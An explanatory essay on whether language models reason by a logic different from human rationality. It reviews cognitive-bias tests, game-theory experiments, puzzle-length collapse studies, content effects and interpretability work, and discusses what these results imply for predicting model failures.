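# Do language models reason in a logic different from human rationality, and how would that difference matter for safety?

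## What a "different logic" could mean, and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that the leading models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. It also describes a polarised debate over what explains these scores. Some researchers credit the models with human-like abilities, while others attribute the scores to memorised text and shallow pattern matching.

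Part of that dispute is about reasoning. This matters for safety because if a model reasons by different rules or processes than a person does, the people who rely on it may be unable to predict where it will fail, or to check its work the way they would check a colleague's. But the claim that models have "a different logic" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for another.

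### Norm, pattern and process

Someone who calls a model's logic alien may be talking about the norm for its reasoning, the standard that makes one conclusion correct and another a mistake. They may instead mean the pattern of its right and wrong answers over many problems, or the process inside the machine that leads from question to answer.

Arithmetic shows that two systems can share a norm but differ in their processes and patterns of answers. A child who counts on her fingers and a pocket calculator give the same answers to small sums, though their processes have almost nothing in common. With seven-digit numbers, their answers differ too, because the child starts to make mistakes. These count as mistakes because the same rules of arithmetic still apply to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses arithmetic for a similar purpose. Peano's axioms, which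 define arithmetic on the natural numbers, set the standard for children and adults alike, but they don't describe how anyone does mental arithmetic and would be a poor way to teach it. Even a purely descriptive theory of how people add has to presuppose some such norm, because without one nothing distinguishes adding two numbers from writing their digits side by side.

Claims about pattern are the easiest to test, since the tester needs only the model's answers to a set of questions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as a wholly empirical question whether an AI system's behaviour fits the norms of rationality, for instance whether its outputs contradict one another. Whether the system counts as reasoning at all is, on its account, largely a conceptual question. Testing claims about process requires evidence from inside the model, or experiments that can distinguish two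 processes that usually produce the same answers.

### Human rationality as a standard and as a practice

"Human rationality" is also ambiguous. It can mean a norm for how people ought to reason. The philosopher Edward Stein called the most familiar account of that norm the "Standard Picture", which holds that people ought to reason by principles based on logic, probability theory and the like. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) adopted this definition when they tested seven models in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, so "irrational" in their study means only a breach of logic or probability.

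"Human rationality" can also mean how people actually reason, including their shortcuts and regular mistakes. In *Reason and Rationality*, Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999) distinguish the descriptive project of finding out how people reason, the normative project of finding the right standards, and the evaluative project of measuring people against those standards. Much of the argument over language models confuses these projects. A model that never broke a law of probability would be fully rational by the Standard Picture and, for that reason, quite unlike a person. The complaint that a model "lacks human rationality" could describe that model, or one that fails the normative standard because it makes all the mistakes people make.

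Not everyone judges rationality by the Standard Picture. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed bounded rationality, the idea that a theory of rational behaviour should fit the information and computing capacity an organism actually has. An example from the statistician Leonard Savage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, shows why. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π, and computing it would cost more than the prize. A sensible person would guess, but a perfectly rational bettor would have to work out the digit because it follows from the definition of π.

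If guessing can be sensible, departing from the norms of logic and probability is not always a fault. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky catalogued cognitive biases, which are regular departures of human judgement from those norms. Gerd Gigerenzer, their best-known critic, argues that some of these biases are good adaptations to the environments in which people use them. Language models also have limits, but not those of human memory and attention, so a shortcut that is reasonable for a person may not be reasonable for a model.

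Even when everyone agrees on the norm, a wrong answer can have two explanations. The reasoner may lack the underlying ability, called competence, or may have it but make an error in performance, for example from tiredness or misreading the question. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction to explain how speakers who know a grammar can still produce ungrammatical sentences. On what Samuels and colleagues call the pessimistic interpretation, the experiments on cognitive bias reveal a defect of competence, meaning that most people do not have the right principles to apply. Millière and Buckner apply the distinction to language models. A model can pass a test without having the ability being tested, because the questions or similar ones were in its training text. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to that ability.

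### Two problems that most people get wrong

Kahneman and Tversky's Linda problem is about probability. In the version Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave their models, Linda is 31, single, very intelligent and outspoken. She studied philosophy, dealt extensively with questions of equality and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Which is most likely: that she is a bank clerk, that she is active in the feminist movement, or that she is a bank clerk and active in the feminist movement?

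Most people rank the last statement above the first. Write A for "Linda is a bank clerk" and B for "Linda is active in the feminist movement". Then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since P(B given A) is at most 1, P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). Counting gives the same result. Take 200 women who fit the description and suppose that ten of them are bank clerks. If nine of those ten are feminists, the chance of "bank clerk" is 5% and the chance of "bank clerk and feminist" is 4.5%. If all ten are, the two chances are equal. No arrangement puts the conjunction ahead, and nothing in Linda's biography bears on the matter.

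Samuels and colleagues report that in an early version with eight statements to rank, 89% of people with no training in statistics ranked the conjunction above "bank teller", as did 85% of a group of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school.

The Wason selection task, named after the psychologist Peter Wason, tests deductive reasoning. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must one turn over to find out whether the rule holds?

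The answer is E and 7, because only a card with a vowel and an odd number can break the rule. E might have an odd number on its back, and 7 might have a vowel. K doesn't matter because the rule applies only to cards with a vowel. The 4 doesn't matter either, because the rule allows both vowels and consonants on its back.

Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, report that five of the first 128 students to whom Wason gave the problem got it right. The most common answer, from 46%, was the vowel and the even number, and another 33% chose the vowel alone. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* attributes the error to confusing "if there is no even number, there is no vowel", which follows from the rule, with "if there is an even number, there is a vowel", which does not. Turning the 4 tests only the second statement.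 Some of Wason's participants turned the 7, found a vowel, and still maintained that they hadn't needed to turn it.

For human success rates, the UCL study cites Bruckmaier and colleagues, who gave both problems to 2,643 students aged 16 to 18 in Luxembourg. 14% of the students solved the card problem, and 16% solved the Linda problem.

These figures show a pattern of answers, but the norm and the process behind it are less certain than the figures make them seem. In one experiment cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asking which description is more frequent instead of more probable cut the error rate in the Linda problem from 77% to 27%. Many people seem to take "probable" in a loose, non-mathematical sense until someone asks them about frequencies. So two students may both rank the feminist bank clerk first while following different norms. One may have misjudged a probability,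 while the other may be answering a different question, about which description suits Linda better.

The card task raises a similar doubt about process. Bruckmaier and colleagues also gave students a version about postage, in which a letter to the USA needs at least a 90-cent stamp and the student must choose which letters to check. It has the same logical form as the vowel rule, but 29% solved it, twice as many as solved the vowel version. A reasoner who attended only to form would do equally well on both. A right answer to the classic versions is not good evidence of competence either, because success on one hardly predicted success on another, and the correlation with mathematical ability was 0.11 for the cards and −0.01 for Linda.

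Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tried to separate some of these things when scoring their models. They marked each answer as correct or incorrect and, separately, as human-like or not. A wrong answer counted as human-like only if it showed the bias psychologists had documented for that problem, and a right answer based on faulty reasoning counted as not human-like. The scheme shows differences that a simple score would not show, and by its measure most of the models' errors were not ones people typically make. Oddly, it also counts a correct, well-argued answer to the card task as human-like, although only about one Luxembourg student in seven found the right cards.

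### From prompt to answer

A model receives the user's text, called a prompt, as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of computation. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adjusts each token's numbers based on those of other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy" (an example from Millière and Buckner), the numbers for "it" come to reflect "class". The numbers computed along the way, which users don't see, are called activations, and they are the closest thing the model has to a train of thought.

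The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. A formula then converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable token. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text, until the answer is complete.

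Suppose a model has worked through the card problem and is about to name the second card. For simplicity, assume only two tokens are possible, "7" with a score of 2 and "4" with a score of 1. At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, which give "7" a probability of 73% and "4" a probability of 27%. At T = 0.5, the formula doubles both scores before taking exponentials, so the exponentials become 54.6 and 7.39 and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. Lower temperatures move the probability of "7" closer to 100%, and higher temperatures move both probabilities closer to 50%.

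The same model, with the same activations up to that point, will therefore name the right card in some runs (complete answers to a prompt) and the wrong one in others. Each sampled token also becomes part of the text used to choose the next one, so an unlikely token near the start can change the rest of a long answer. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, but small numerical differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still make runs diverge.

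The scores come from training. Pretraining adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge quantity of human text. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so the penalty is 0.31 for a token given 73% and 1.31 for one given 27%. This rewards writing as people write, whether or not what they write is true or valid. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) observes that models therefore tend to reproduce the most common patterns of usage.

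Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and rewards whole answers. The reward may depend on which of several responses human judges preferred, or on an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. Pretraining thus pushes a model towards human practice as it appears in text, and automatic checks towards a standard of correctness. Neither determines how the model reaches its answers. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a system trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens, and so cannot reason.

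Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. This text is called written reasoning, or chain of thought, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce it first. On the card problem, a model might go through E, K, 4 and 7 in turn. The model draws this text one token at a time, as it does all its text, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can change the answer that follows. Although the model's activations produce the reasoning, it is not a transcript of them. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it describes what actually led the model to its answer, but the way a model generates text does not guarantee faithfulness.

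### Four views

Some researchers think models reason unlike people, because they fail where people do not and give different answers to the same question. Others think models reason much like people, having learned human shortcuts and the mistakes that go with them from human text. Still others think better training is bringing models closer to the norms of logic and probability, so that they differ from people mainly by making fewer errors. There is also a philosophical doubt about whether a wholly different logic is possible, since if a system shared none of our standards of inference, we might have no grounds for calling what it does reasoning.

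## The case that models reason unlike people

The evidence that models reason unlike people comes mainly from their mistakes. If models had learned human reasoning from human text, we would expect them to make the mistakes people typically make on classic reasoning problems. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that the models mostly made other kinds of mistakes.

### Wrong answers that match no known bias

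The seven models were chatbots from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model gave 120 answers, ten for each of twelve tasks. Nine tasks were classics like the Linda and card problems. The other three were rewritten versions that people find easier, such as the card problem about letters and stamps.

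| Model | Right, sound reasoning | Right, faulty reasoning | Wrong, known human bias | Wrong in another way | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Bard | 35.8% | 23.3% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 4.2% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.0% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 70.0% | 2.5% |
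| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 19.2% | 16.7% | 60.8% | 0.8% |

The seven models got 419 of 840 answers wrong. Only 80 of the wrong answers, about one in five, showed the bias that psychologists had documented for the task. GPT-3.5 showed such biases most often, in 21.7% of its answers, which made up a third of its errors.

Some of the other errors are strange. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi print one run of the stamp problem in which Bard went through the four letters, correctly explained why the third and the fourth both needed turning over, and then gave the answer as the fourth alone. Another example comes from the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The quizmaster opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three, but people tend to think it makes no difference, because two closed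 doors remain and each looks equally likely. The smallest Llama 2 also answered that it made no difference, but it gave an argument that people who get the problem wrong don't usually give. It said that staying would lose and switching would win, and so "in either case, the outcome is the same".

Results on the rewritten tasks also suggest that the models don't reason like people. The Luxembourg students had done better on the stamp version than on the vowel version, but GPT-4 fell from nine right answers in ten on the vowel version to six in ten on the stamp version, and Claude 2 fell from six to four. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the classic wording was in the models' training text. Only one of the three rewritten tasks, about what a positive HIV test implies, was generally easier for the models than the original, and the Llama models did no better on it.

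Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's second main finding is that the models were inconsistent. Given the same prompt ten times, GPT-4 solved the Linda problem six times and failed it four times. They count this inconsistency as a further kind of irrationality. It is hard to compare with human behavior, because nobody asked each student the same question ten times, and a student would remember the earlier attempts. What the variation shows about a model's reasoning is also a separate question from whether its mistakes look human.

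The scoring weakens the study's main result in two ways. First, it counts well-argued right answers as human-like, so GPT-4 scored as the most human-like model, at 73.3%, largely by solving problems that most people fail. Second, it counts even a slip in arithmetic as not human-like, although people make such slips too, and all the models did worse on the tasks that involved calculation. On Wason's original card problem, about one student in six gave neither the right answer nor either of the two common mistakes, and a strict application of the scheme would class some of those students as not human-like. Without a human sample scored by the same rule, it is unclear how low "one in five" is.

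The results for individual tasks also look more human than the total does. In the vowel version of the card task, all ten of Bard's answers were the typical human mistake. Claude 2 failed the Linda problem eight times, and at least seven of those failures were the human error. These are the two best-known problems, and much of the contrast with people comes from other tasks and from the weak Llama models, which together made more than half of the mistakes. The study shows that a system trained on human text can fail in unhuman ways, but not how often current models do, because all seven models it tested are now long out of date.

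### A guessing game and a dominant strategy

Game theory provides another norm for testing models, and here they differ from people in a more surprising direction. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. Economists call it a beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick.

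If the other players choose at random, the average will be about 50, and the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, then 15, and so on down to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. People usually stop after one or two steps of this reasoning.

Alekseenko and colleagues copied sixteen scenarios from five earlier experiments on people and collected fifty answers per scenario from each of five models: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In the scenario with eighteen players and a target of two-thirds of the average, people in the original experiment averaged 36.73, while the models' averages ranged from 2.80 (Llama 4 Maverick) to 22.24 (GPT-4o mini). With a target of half the average, people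 averaged 27.05, and the models' averages ranged from 2.00 to 20.42.

A player wins this game by judging how far the others will reason, so the equilibrium is the right choice only if they reason all the way to it. Two-thirds of the students' average of 36.73 is about 24.5, so against them a guess of 22 would have done well, while a guess of 3 would probably have lost. A lower guess therefore doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. The prompt also makes the comparison harder, because each model was told that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. That leaves open whether the model should play like a first-year student or try to beat one.

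The models also adjusted to their opponents much as people do. All five chose lower numbers against a conference audience than against students, and lower numbers against people who score well on a test of cognitive reflection than against those who score badly. They differed from people mainly in how low their numbers were.

The two-player version is the part that earned the study its reputation. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, described the models as "hyper-rational but stumped by simple concepts", and the simple concept is that of a dominant strategy. With two players and a target of two-thirds of the average, there is no need to guess what the opponent will do. Let the two numbers be a and b, with a the lower. The target is

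(2/3) × (a + b)/2 = (a + b)/3.

The midpoint of the two numbers is (a + b)/2, and the target lies below it because b is above zero. Anything below the midpoint is closer to a than to b, so the lower number always wins. For example, if the players choose 30 and 40, the target is 23.3, and 30 wins.

So 0 beats every other number and ties with another 0. A higher choice, say 20, beats only numbers above 20, ties with 20, and loses to anything lower. Choosing 0 is therefore never worse and sometimes better, which makes it a weakly dominant strategy. The argument fails with eighteen players, because the others can keep the average high enough to leave a very low number far from the target.

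Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the 500 explanations that the models gave in the two-player scenarios, and it found none that explained why 0 is dominant. In a typical answer, GPT-4o mini supposed that the students would choose around 50, took two-thirds to get 33, allowed for opponents who think the same way, and settled on 22. That reasoning is sensible for a crowd, but it misses that 0 is dominant against a single opponent.

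Most people also miss the dominant strategy, which is to choose 0. In the original experiment, 10% of the students chose 0, as did 37% of an audience at conferences on decision-making in economics and psychology. The models most resemble people in this respect, so it is odd to offer it as proof of an alien logic. The test was also stricter for models, since a person only had to choose 0, while a model also had to state the dominance argument. Llama 4 averaged 0.88 against the conference audience, so it must have chosen 0 in most of its runs, which is more often than the experts did.

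The combination does look unusual. The models followed the chain of "they think that I think" almost to its end, but gave no sign of noticing that the lower number wins when there is only one opponent. A person who reasoned that far would probably notice. The models' apparent sophistication also doesn't carry over to every game. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, in which each of two candidates spreads 100 campaign trips over nine states, and whoever makes more trips to a state wins it. No allocation is best against all others. In a tournament with equal numbers of human and model strategies, people took all of the top ten places, and the models tended to submit simpler, more stereotyped allocations. The people were volunteers, and more than half had a background in mathematics, science or computing, so they weren't a representative sample.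 Still, a general tendency to hyper-rational play should have shown up there as well.

### Approximate retrieval

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes how Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, explains such mixtures of strength and weakness. His working hypothesis is that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval", drawing on worked solutions in its training text and joining pieces that resemble the present problem into a plausible answer. In his view, this falls between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the written reasoning to muttering to oneself to jog one's memory. It makes a good continuation more likely, whether or not it describes any steps the model went through. He cites experiments in which his laboratory altered that text.

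The hypothesis would also explain why models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and so training can reward correct ones. Kambhampati thinks a model can earn those rewards by learning from many examples what the steps look like, without learning a procedure it could apply everywhere.

Thomas McCoy and colleagues had made a related argument in 2023, in *Embers of Autoregression*. They proposed understanding language models through the task the models are trained on, which is predicting the next word. A system trained this way should make more errors when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text than when it is a likely one, even if the task is equally easy in both cases.

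Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could use what she calls surface-level shortcuts to score very well on a set of visual puzzles designed to require analogy. A shortcut is a cue that happens to go with the right answer. For example, a pupil who adds whenever a problem contains the word "altogether" will pass many tests, then fail without warning on a question that uses the word differently. Mitchell worries that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, and that people then can't tell when to trust it, particularly in fields where nobody can easily check the answer.

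If models retrieve answers, their difficulties should depend more on what is common in text than on what people find hard. In the study of cognitive biases, GPT-3.5 solved the Monty Hall problem, which is known for misleading people, in all twenty runs, and it sometimes identified the problem by name. In twenty runs of the two card problems, it never found the right answer. It would be very hard to find a person with that record. But the card problem is also famous, and its solution is in many textbooks, so having the answer in the training text is evidently not enough. Unless someone can say beforehand which solutions a model will retrieve, "approximate retrieval" can explain almost any pattern of success and failure. The new proofs that models have found for open mathematical problems are a greater challenge to the hypothesis. Kambhampati accepts those results and disputes only the common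 account of how the models arrive at them.

### Puzzles that get longer

A sharper test is to make a problem longer while keeping its method the same. Someone who knows the method will need more time but no new idea. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran this test on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of discs of different sizes sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1, or 31 moves for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

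The team tested reasoning models of early 2025, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which differed from model to model, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both kinds. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they were well below their output limit.

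Two results bear directly on whether the models had a method. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four in a puzzle about ferrying actors and their agents across a river, under rules about who may be left with whom. It failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes eleven moves, although it almost always solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggest as an explanation that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, which fits the retrieval hypothesis.

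Critics replied within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the tests measured how much models can write rather than how well they reason, and that a long solution is not necessarily a difficult one. It also objects that the team had not checked whether all of its puzzles had solutions. That was a real fault, since a boat for three can't take six or more pairs across under these rules. But neither objection applies to the river puzzle with three pairs, which has a short solution.

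Another reply is that the collapse may come from small errors adding up. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeats the Tower of Hanoi test with randomly labelled discs, to rule out memorised solutions. It finds the same fall in accuracy, which fits a curve for accumulating small random errors. For example, if a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 31 moves without error 73% of the time, 255 moves about 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves about three times in 100,000. Its accuracy would collapse even though it reasons in the same way about small and large towers. In Chomsky's terms, this would be a failure of performance rather than competence.

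It would also be a rather human failure. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, which welcomed the Apple results, concedes that many people go wrong on a tower of eight discs, but replies that people built computers to do such things reliably. That is a fair complaint about the models' usefulness, but it grants that people fail similarly. Shojaee and colleagues tested no people, so their study can't show that a person given the procedure, 25 attempts and no pencil would have done better. The contrast between puzzles is stronger evidence for a difference, because random slips at a constant rate would not ruin an 11-move solution and leave a 31-move one intact.

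Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong. He said they came from a quirk in the training of models now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He gave no figures, and added that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory had found something similar to Apple, said that people want a system that applies a procedure reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning. His point holds whoever is right about the cause of the results.

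### Newer models

Later models still collapse on at least one task of this kind. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data), Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a puzzle built so that neither memory nor a shortcut could help. The puzzle is to reconstruct a hidden rule one term at a time. Each term has its own switch and three of the twelve inputs, and it is true when the switch and all three inputs are on. The rule outputs 1 if an odd number of terms are true and 0 otherwise.

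The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples with their outputs, and must name the three inputs of the next term. For each example, it has to count how many of the known terms are true and flip the output if the count is odd. The result shows whether the next term is true in that example. The model then looks for the three inputs that fit all 32 examples. There are 220 possible triples, so a random guess succeeds less than once in 200 attempts. With more known terms, the counting takes longer but the method stays the same.

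With 15 known terms, Sol was right in ten out of ten attempts and Opus in six. With 127 terms, each was right in three out of 100, and with 255, Sol was right in one out of 100 and Opus in none. Koplow and colleagues then let the models write and run code. With 127 terms, Sol was right in 50 out of 50 attempts and Opus in 49, and with 255, both had success rates near or above 90%.

These results count against both sides. Koplow and colleagues generated the rules at random, so Sol can't have retrieved its ten right answers at 15 terms from anything it had read. It must have worked them out, at least in the sense of applying known steps to a new case. Both models could write a program that solved the long versions, so they had a correct general method, but they couldn't carry it out unaided. Having the method in view wasn't enough, at least for small models. When Koplow and colleagues let two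 small Qwen models write a working program and then took away the means of running it, both fell back to chance on the next term, even with three opportunities to revise. The Apple team had seen the same thing when it put the procedure in the prompt.

Nobody gave the puzzle to people, so we don't know whether they would do any differently. At 127 terms it involves some 4,000 separate checks, and a sensible person would write a program for it, as the models did. Bubeck may also be right about the Apple puzzles, since this is a different task. But the general pattern that the Apple team described, in which accuracy breaks down as a familiar procedure gets longer, had not disappeared by mid-2026.

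Some of the best recent evidence that models reason unlike people comes from unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. At least two people without special training have solved each game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a confident but false theory. GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem. In one game it correctly identified mirroring, but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi and never used what it had found. This looks like approximate retrieval, though people also draw on games they know when they face an unfamiliar one.

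OpenAI replied that the test caused part of the failure. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when it ran the model with different software, which kept the model's earlier reasoning available from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. Under that set-up, unlike the people who had solved these games, the model could not remember what it had worked out a minute before.

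## The case that models reason much as people do

Kambhampati thinks that models do something closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. Many researchers who disagree with him would agree that models match patterns, but they think people do too. The psychologist Gary Lupyan (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, calls pattern matching a key ingredient of real intelligence rather than an alternative to it. On this view, models tend to succeed and fail where people do because they learned from human text. If a wrong answer proves that a model isn't really reasoning, the same answer from a person should prove that people aren't either.

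Bubeck makes the bolder claim that an OpenAI model "is reasoning like a human would". He was answering a question from Quanta Magazine about whether anything outside the model, such as the proof-checking program Lean, had helped it solve a famous mathematical problem in May 2026. He added that people don't use Lean when they reason. In that context he was mainly denying outside help, which is a narrower claim than that the model thinks as people do. He also pointed to the published chain of thought, but OpenAI had published only a summary, which two experts rewrote using another OpenAI model. Experiments that give people and models the same questions are better evidence.

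### Believable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument from two premises to a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives this example: "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers." Both premises and the conclusion are true, but the argument is invalid because the same form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, as in "All insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects."

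The opposite case is a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, such as "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales walk." The first premise is false, but if it were true, whales would walk.

People tend to accept the argument about roses and reject the one about whales. Psychologists call this a content effect, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether the conclusion follows from the premises. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

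*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency in models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. The researchers wrote new problems, so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and gave them to people as well. Both groups judged syllogisms more accurately when belief and logic favoured the same answer. Syllogisms that people found harder also tended to be harder for the models, and the models were less confident on those that people took longer to answer.

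Results on the card problem were more mixed. People and models both did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, but they made different mistakes. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, while the models more often picked a card the rule doesn't apply to, like the K in Wason's version. This difference is uncertain, because some of the models' errors looked more human when their answers were scored another way.

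In 2025, Poddar and colleagues still found a content effect in twelve of fourteen models, though it had almost disappeared in the strongest. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) found the effect in reasoning about what is obligatory and about what is known. Cognitive scientists commonly assume that people find reasoning about obligations easier, but the models were not consistently better at it. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) looks for the cause of the effect in the models' internal representations.

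### Turning around north of Chicago

Everyday questions test the view more directly, since most human reasoning isn't about syllogisms. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 433 such questions to 46 models and a selection of them to each of 142 people. In one question, Chicago is north of a man called Ali, he turns around, and the respondent has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of him. It is still north, because turning around doesn't change his location. The answer is the same if Chicago is replaced by a painting, so a reasoner with an abstract grasp of compass directions should find the two questions equally easy.

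People were right 64% of the time on compass questions about distant things, such as cities, and 58% of the time on those about nearby things, such as paintings. Models also did worse with nearby things. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that Chicago brings to mind an outdoor scene in which north is a fixed direction, while a painting brings to mind an indoor scene, such as a museum, where people are unlikely to think in compass directions. But the gap between people's two scores is small, and both are close to the 50% that guessing would give. Studdiford and Lupyan also write that people did better on questions about front and back when the objects were nearby, but their own figures are 67% for nearby things and 75% for distant ones.

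Other questions produced much larger effects. When told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the question was about stew instead, fewer than 1% gave the correct answer. People were also twice as likely to think the table got wet when an empty teapot was knocked over as when an empty jar was. The models' accuracy also varied with such details, in roughly the same way as people's.

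Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of a very short story. A reader may suppose that the story mentions the stove because Ali is about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. If so, the models would still resemble people, since they seem to fill in the same background, but in how they understand stories and not necessarily in how they draw conclusions from them.

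People answered 71% of the questions correctly. Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google, matched them best. It got 61% right, and its performance across 22 types of question had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs. Carelessness doesn't explain the human mistakes. When Studdiford and Lupyan repeated questions that a second group of people had got wrong, the same people tended to get them wrong again, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers. Studdiford and Lupyan also checked for chatbots among the online participants and found no sign of any.

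They then looked inside the models to find out what each attention head, one of the many separate parts of the attention mechanism, responds to. They altered every question in two ways, changing either the relation (such as "north" to "south"), which alters the right answer, or the object (such as "painting" to "mountain"), which does not. They ran the model on the original question, but replaced one head's activations with those it had produced for the altered question, and measured how far the scores of the two possible answers moved. They classed a head as content-sensitive if it had more effect when the object changed, and as abstraction-sensitive if it had more effect when the relation changed.

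Finally, they ablated the heads by setting their output to zero. Removing even a few of the most content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the match between the model's answers and people's. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing heads at random. This pattern held on average across the fifteen models they analysed this way. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because they match patterns.

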